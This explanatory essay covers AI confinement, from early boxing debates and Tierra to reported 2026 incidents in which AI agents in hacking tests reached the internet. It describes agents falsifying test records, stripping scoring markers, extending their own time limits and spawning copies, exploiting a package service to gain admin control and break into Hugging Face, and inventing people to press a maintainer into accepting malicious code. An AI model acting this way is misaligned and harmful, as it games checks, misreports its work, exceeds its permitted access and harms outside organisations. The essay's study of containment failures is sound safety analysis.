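People may react to a program in a box even if they never receive anything from it. In the 2010 discussion below *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, one reader argued that a guard might open the box out of concern for the minds inside it. The reader thought that "the winning move is not to play" and that anyone designing a quarantine was bound to miss something.

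Christiano disagreed. He was confident in the quarantine and thought the weak point was the test for safe AI. Another reader said the AI could have such influence even if nobody cared about imaginary people, because the problem was cooperation among real people. This reader agreed with Christiano that the danger exists before anyone builds a box, but thought a running AI would affect people more because it is more tangible. Christiano replied that running the AI this way was no worse than having its code exist, though he agreed that the code's existence was probably dangerous.

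Someone else suggested choosing guards who feel no sympathy for minds inside a computer. A reader answered that such guards would have other weaknesses, and might hope that the AI had written a get-rich-quick scheme that worked. The best guard would be someone whose employer could beat anything the AI offered.

Elsewhere in the thread, Christiano conceded that he didn't believe a quarantine would last long if the AI inside did productive work for society. He expected the AI to be let out "without ever saying anything at all", and saw little hope except to solve the safety problem before many people knew that the AI existed. A participant in *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever* similarly expected that if people knew about an isolated superintelligence, many would try to break in.

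Burglars and sympathetic guards would act on what they believed about the locked room, even if the program inside only counted to ten. So "no dependence" and "no detection" can hold, as Christiano maintained, but "no harm" may fail if the burglars get in and find a more dangerous program.

What the program does matters a great deal if the concern is for conscious minds inside the computer, even though nobody outside can tell what it is doing. None of the four meanings of "no effect" covers harm to those minds. Chalmers wrote that if the AI systems in a simulation are conscious, switching it off would be "a form of genocide". He suggested leaving them isolated and slowing down the clock while people work on other systems. At a thousandth of the normal speed, an hour inside would take about six weeks outside, and the minds might not notice any change if everything slowed down equally. Someone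 would have to keep paying for the electricity.

In the locked room, the engineer could save the memory before cutting the power, so that the program could be restarted later. But the saved copy would also need guarding, and keeping it conflicts with the advice to erase an encrypted program's memory after each run. Alternatively, a timer in the enforcing layer could cut the power at a fixed hour. The engineer would then have no decision to make in the evening, so worry about the minds inside could not lead to a last-minute release. The timer would not help the minds, so the engineer would have to decide before starting the first program whether it is acceptable to run it at all.

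## Isolation in practice

The locked room is imaginary, but researchers have run self-modifying programs since at least the early 1990s, usually under looser confinement. In 2026, AI agents that several companies were testing got into other organisations' computers. These agents were language models that worked through tasks step by step, using tools such as a command line. They did not rewrite themselves, and nearly all of their sandboxes were connected to something outside, by design or by mistake.

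### Programs that rewrite themselves

The ecologist Tom Ray described an early example in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Tierra was a simulated computer full of programs that copied themselves. Ray wrote a single ancestor program, 80 instructions long, and put it in a memory with room for 60,000. Tierra gave each program some processor time in turn. When the memory filled up, it deleted programs, mostly old ones and those that made errors. It also flipped bits at random, so offspring could differ from their parents.

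Ray wrote only the ancestor, and the other programs evolved from it. Short programs took less time to copy, so they tended to spread. Some programs of 45 instructions had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. Other programs then evolved resistance to these parasites, and some took over the parasites' processor time to make more copies of themselves. The shortest program that could copy itself unaided had 22 instructions.

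Ray chose a simulated computer for Tierra partly so that nothing could escape. None of its 32 instructions could open a file or send a message, and the real processor could not execute them. On any other computer, a Tierra program would be only data, like a word-processor document.

This is close to total isolation. Ray's argument is good as long as the simulator has no bugs as serious as those in Super Mario Brothers. Tierra's programs were less likely than human players to find such a bug, because Tierra favoured only programs that copied themselves, and one that crashed the simulator would have left no offspring.

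The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, is closer to the AI that worries safety researchers. It is a coding agent that edits its own Python code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to prove that a change is worthwhile, but this one tries the change and tests the result. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it write a modified version of itself, and tests the new version on programming problems. Versions that still work go into the archive, where they can be picked for further modification.

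After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a version of SWE-bench, a test that uses real bugs from open-source software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model inside the agent never changed, so all the gains came from the code around it.

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with a strict time limit, kept a record of each version's ancestry, and reported no harmful code. But some agents produced false reports of running tests, with made-up records showing that the code had passed. The researchers then asked the system to fix this problem, and scored it with a program that looked for certain markers in the agents' output. One agent removed the markers, despite an instruction not to, and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

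The sandbox did not fully isolate the agents, because they needed a connection to the language model, which ran on its supplier's computers. *Hyperagents* (2026), which shares some researchers with the earlier project, lets an agent also edit the procedure it uses to make changes. The induction argument covers both systems as long as nothing in the sandbox can edit the sandbox.

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported problems with its AI Scientist, a system that generated research ideas, wrote and ran experiments, and wrote papers about them. When some experiments ran past their time limit, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run it changed the code to start a new copy of itself. Each copy then started another, and someone had to step in to stop them. Sakana had used little sandboxing, and recommended containers, restricted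 internet access and limits on storage.

One system changed a time limit and the other changed a set of markers. People had left both controls within the systems' reach, and neither system escaped from anything. In the locked room, the clock that ends each hour is part of the enforcing layer, and no successor can edit it.

### OpenAI's package service

Before AI companies release a model, they measure how well it can hack, with some safeguards turned off to see its full ability. OpenAI ran one such test, ExploitGym, in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and its disclosure of 21 July called the environment "highly isolated" (OpenAI, 2026). But the agents could install software through a service on OpenAI's network that downloaded packages from the internet and kept copies.

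According to OpenAI's later technical report, the trouble began during training in May, when some agents had tasks that depended on files they could not reach. One of them left a note on the package service asking for a missing file, and soon agents in separate sandboxes were using the service as a message board. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw part of this around that time.

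On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The person on call advised that staff did not need to stop it. A week later, the agents' heavy use made the service fail, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July.

The next day, agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. They worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used customers' accounts on four other services.

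Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents got out, and staff connected the two events the next day. OpenAI then stopped the tests, rebuilt the affected systems and, on 25 July, ended all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. It is redesigning its sandboxes on the assumption that any single part may fail.

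The agents were trying to get the answers to the test and showed no sign of seeking freedom for its own sake. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from this group. Agents that could spend longer on a task were more likely to join in. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than 99% when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers' agents.

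Lampson's rules would have excluded this arrangement. The package service kept whatever the agents left on it, which gave them a memory that lasted between runs. On 19 July, agents from a different model found key material that earlier agents had left there and used it to regain administrator access. The service was also connected to the internet, which broke the rule of transitivity. OpenAI similarly warned that shared services can provide "transitive paths" out of a sandbox.

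The package service was therefore part of the layer enforcing the isolation, whether or not OpenAI saw it that way. It was ordinary third-party software with several undiscovered flaws, and nobody had proved it secure.

### Simulated targets and real ones

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had reached the internet in six of them and broken into the systems of three organisations. All six runs used environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers. The agent's task was to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's instructions told the agent that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

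Four of the runs involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real website, and the agents got into a database containing several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another run, an agent published harmful software for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from it to gain further access.

The earliest of these runs took place in April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until 24 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search that found another case, from January, which had gone unnoticed until August. Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It later announced that METR, an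 organisation that evaluates AI models, would conduct an independent investigation with access to transcripts and employees.

The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that a target was real. The oldest carried on. Another noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, but the false statement about internet access probably made matters worse, since it gave each model a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. A program in the locked room would be right to believe that its actions could not reach anyone.

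Other companies had used the same environments. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests, again because the site shared a name with the fictional target. Meta then confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness at a company it did not name. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026).

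Google took longer to disclose its intrusions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a September news story on his weblog in which Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, during a test also run by Irregular. Google had known since July but thought the intrusions did not warrant disclosure, because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified a company as real.

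Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems to its controls on internet access. It says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because the records of a hacking test are full of activity that looks like an attack, and ordinary monitoring tools flag most of it.

### A test with open internet access

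*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge. AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems but deliberately left them connected to the internet. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the task and took actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

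In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts did real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff shut everything down within an hour. AISI has since begun adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. Staff will also have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

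News reports tended to call all of these incidents escapes. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), Anthropic described its models as having "broken out", but Anthropic's own report uses that phrase only for OpenAI's models. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, includes the AISI case among agents breaking out of safety tests, but AISI says that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. The barrier around AISI's own systems held, but no barrier protected other people's systems. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that setup.

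Several smaller cases also involved connections that people had allowed. A US testing firm let Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reach a short list of websites for software maintenance. EDRM reports that the list included GitHub, where the model found the answers to its test. Willison writes that outside researchers found OpenAI's agents exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis during a web research task. The Wikimedia Foundation later confirmed that OpenAI's agents had edited its sites too. In October, The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website.

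Nobody knows how many such cases there have been. Most of the detailed accounts come from the companies responsible. Google's silence and the researchers' discovery suggest that the public list is incomplete.

### What each sandbox allowed

None of the environments in these incidents came close to total isolation. The table compares the main ones with Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Environment | Connections people allowed | Why they wanted them | What went wrong |
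|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | None | Not needed | No reported escape |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model on its supplier's computers | The agents could not work without it | Agents falsified records inside the sandbox |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym | A package service on the company's network | Agents needed to install software | Agents exploited flaws in the service |
| Irregular's tests for Anthropic | None, as far as Anthropic knew | Not applicable | The internet was reachable by mistake |
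| AISI's hacking challenge | The whole internet | Agents could find tools as a real attacker would | Agents used it against outsiders |
| Kimi K3's test | A few websites | Software maintenance | One of the websites had the answers |

There were serious reasons for these connections. A test that withholds tools a criminal would have may underestimate what a model can do, and the developer may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for this reason. OpenAI's package service was itself a safety measure, because with it the agents didn't need to contact public websites directly.

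The engineer could get some of the same benefits without a live connection by copying a large collection of software, and even part of the internet, into the locked room before the first program starts. The agents would have fewer tools than a real attacker, and someone would have to keep the collection up to date, but nothing the agents did with it would reach anyone. This would not have helped with every task, since testing whether an agent can deceive a software maintainer requires a real maintainer or a convincing imitation.

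### The part that self-modification played

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the AI Scientist changed their own code. The agents in the 2026 incidents wrote and ran a lot of new code, but none of the published reports describes an agent rewriting its own model or choosing which model would replace it. Any sufficiently capable program with the same connections could have caused the failures. That fits the earlier conclusion that self-replacement adds little to what a program can do against a fixed layer.

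OpenAI's training came closest to self-modification. It rewards successful attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make similar attempts more likely. Some agents succeeded by cheating or tampering with their surroundings, so the training reinforced those behaviors. OpenAI found that such tampering became more common during one training run. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July came from a model that had trained while the earlier board was in use.

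No agent decided what the next version would be like, but the agents' actions influenced it. The people in charge could not assume that a model that had behaved well in April would still do so in July. OpenAI's sandboxes had to hold a changing program, and the changes made it more likely to look for a way out.

Notes on the message board had a similar effect without any change to the model. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, points out that the agents were in separate sandboxes but still changed what the others did by leaving instructions. Someone who examined the model without the messages it would read could not have predicted its behaviour. Similarly, the engineer in the locked room cannot predict what a successor will do by examining it without the data it inherits.

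### Misconfiguration as an explanation

Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. There is a good case for this, since the agents did not have to defeat any barrier to reach the internet, were doing the kind of task Anthropic had set them, and had been misinformed about where they were. They used basic techniques. Irregular thinks that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, though perhaps not as models get stronger.

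Misconfiguration explains less of what happened over the summer as a whole. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in a service that was supposed to be reachable. AISI had configured internet access exactly as it intended, but made a mistake of judgement. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough. Only Irregular's environments, and perhaps Kimi K3's list of websites, had settings that allowed more than intended.

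The misconfiguration was not necessarily bad luck, since the same error affected several of the world's best-funded AI companies and lasted for months at Anthropic. Companies constantly build new test environments and often have two or three days to run a set of tests. The record of industrial control networks suggests that organisations are generally bad at keeping systems separate.

The rarity of the incidents also made the error hard to find. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. But a company that runs such tests 100,000 times at that rate should expect about four bad runs, and is nearly certain to have at least one.

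Capable agents also make configuration errors more dangerous. An ordinary program with an unintended internet connection will usually never use it. An agent that cannot find the answer where it should be starts looking elsewhere, and so tests the configuration far more thoroughly than the people who set it up did. OpenAI warns that a single misconfiguration "may be found and abused" even if everything else is right, and that changes to a working system often accidentally introduce new gaps.

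The developers are probably right about the immediate cause at Irregular, and the critics are right to expect more such errors. OpenAI's remedy is several independent controls, so that one mistake does not defeat the isolation. This should help if the controls are in fact independent. In July, the agents both stored their messages in the package service and got out through it, so its failure defeated more than one purpose.

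Removing the network connection altogether is cruder than restricting it through settings, but easier to check. A setting can be wrong without anyone noticing, and someone can later change it by accident. If a computer has no network hardware and no cable to another machine, no setting can put it on the internet, and an engineer can open the case to confirm that the hardware is absent. A large AI model normally runs on many connected computers, so the isolated room would have to hold all of them, and the test could not use anything outside it.

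### Official responses

Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. Two days later, the Commission gained powers to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover developers of general AI models. At the end of August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had written to more than 30 AI companies.

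In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. By early December it was preparing formal investigations of both, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January, and that fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Officially, the Commission says only that it has asked for information and is assessing the replies.

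The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happened during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption applies, a company could have stricter duties for a model it sells with all its safeguards on than for a stronger one it is testing with the safeguards off.

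A bill in the US Congress has a similar gap. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models on government orders. They would also have to report certain serious events, including loss of control over a model, but only if these happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The ExploitGym run that led to the break-in at Hugging Face was such a test.
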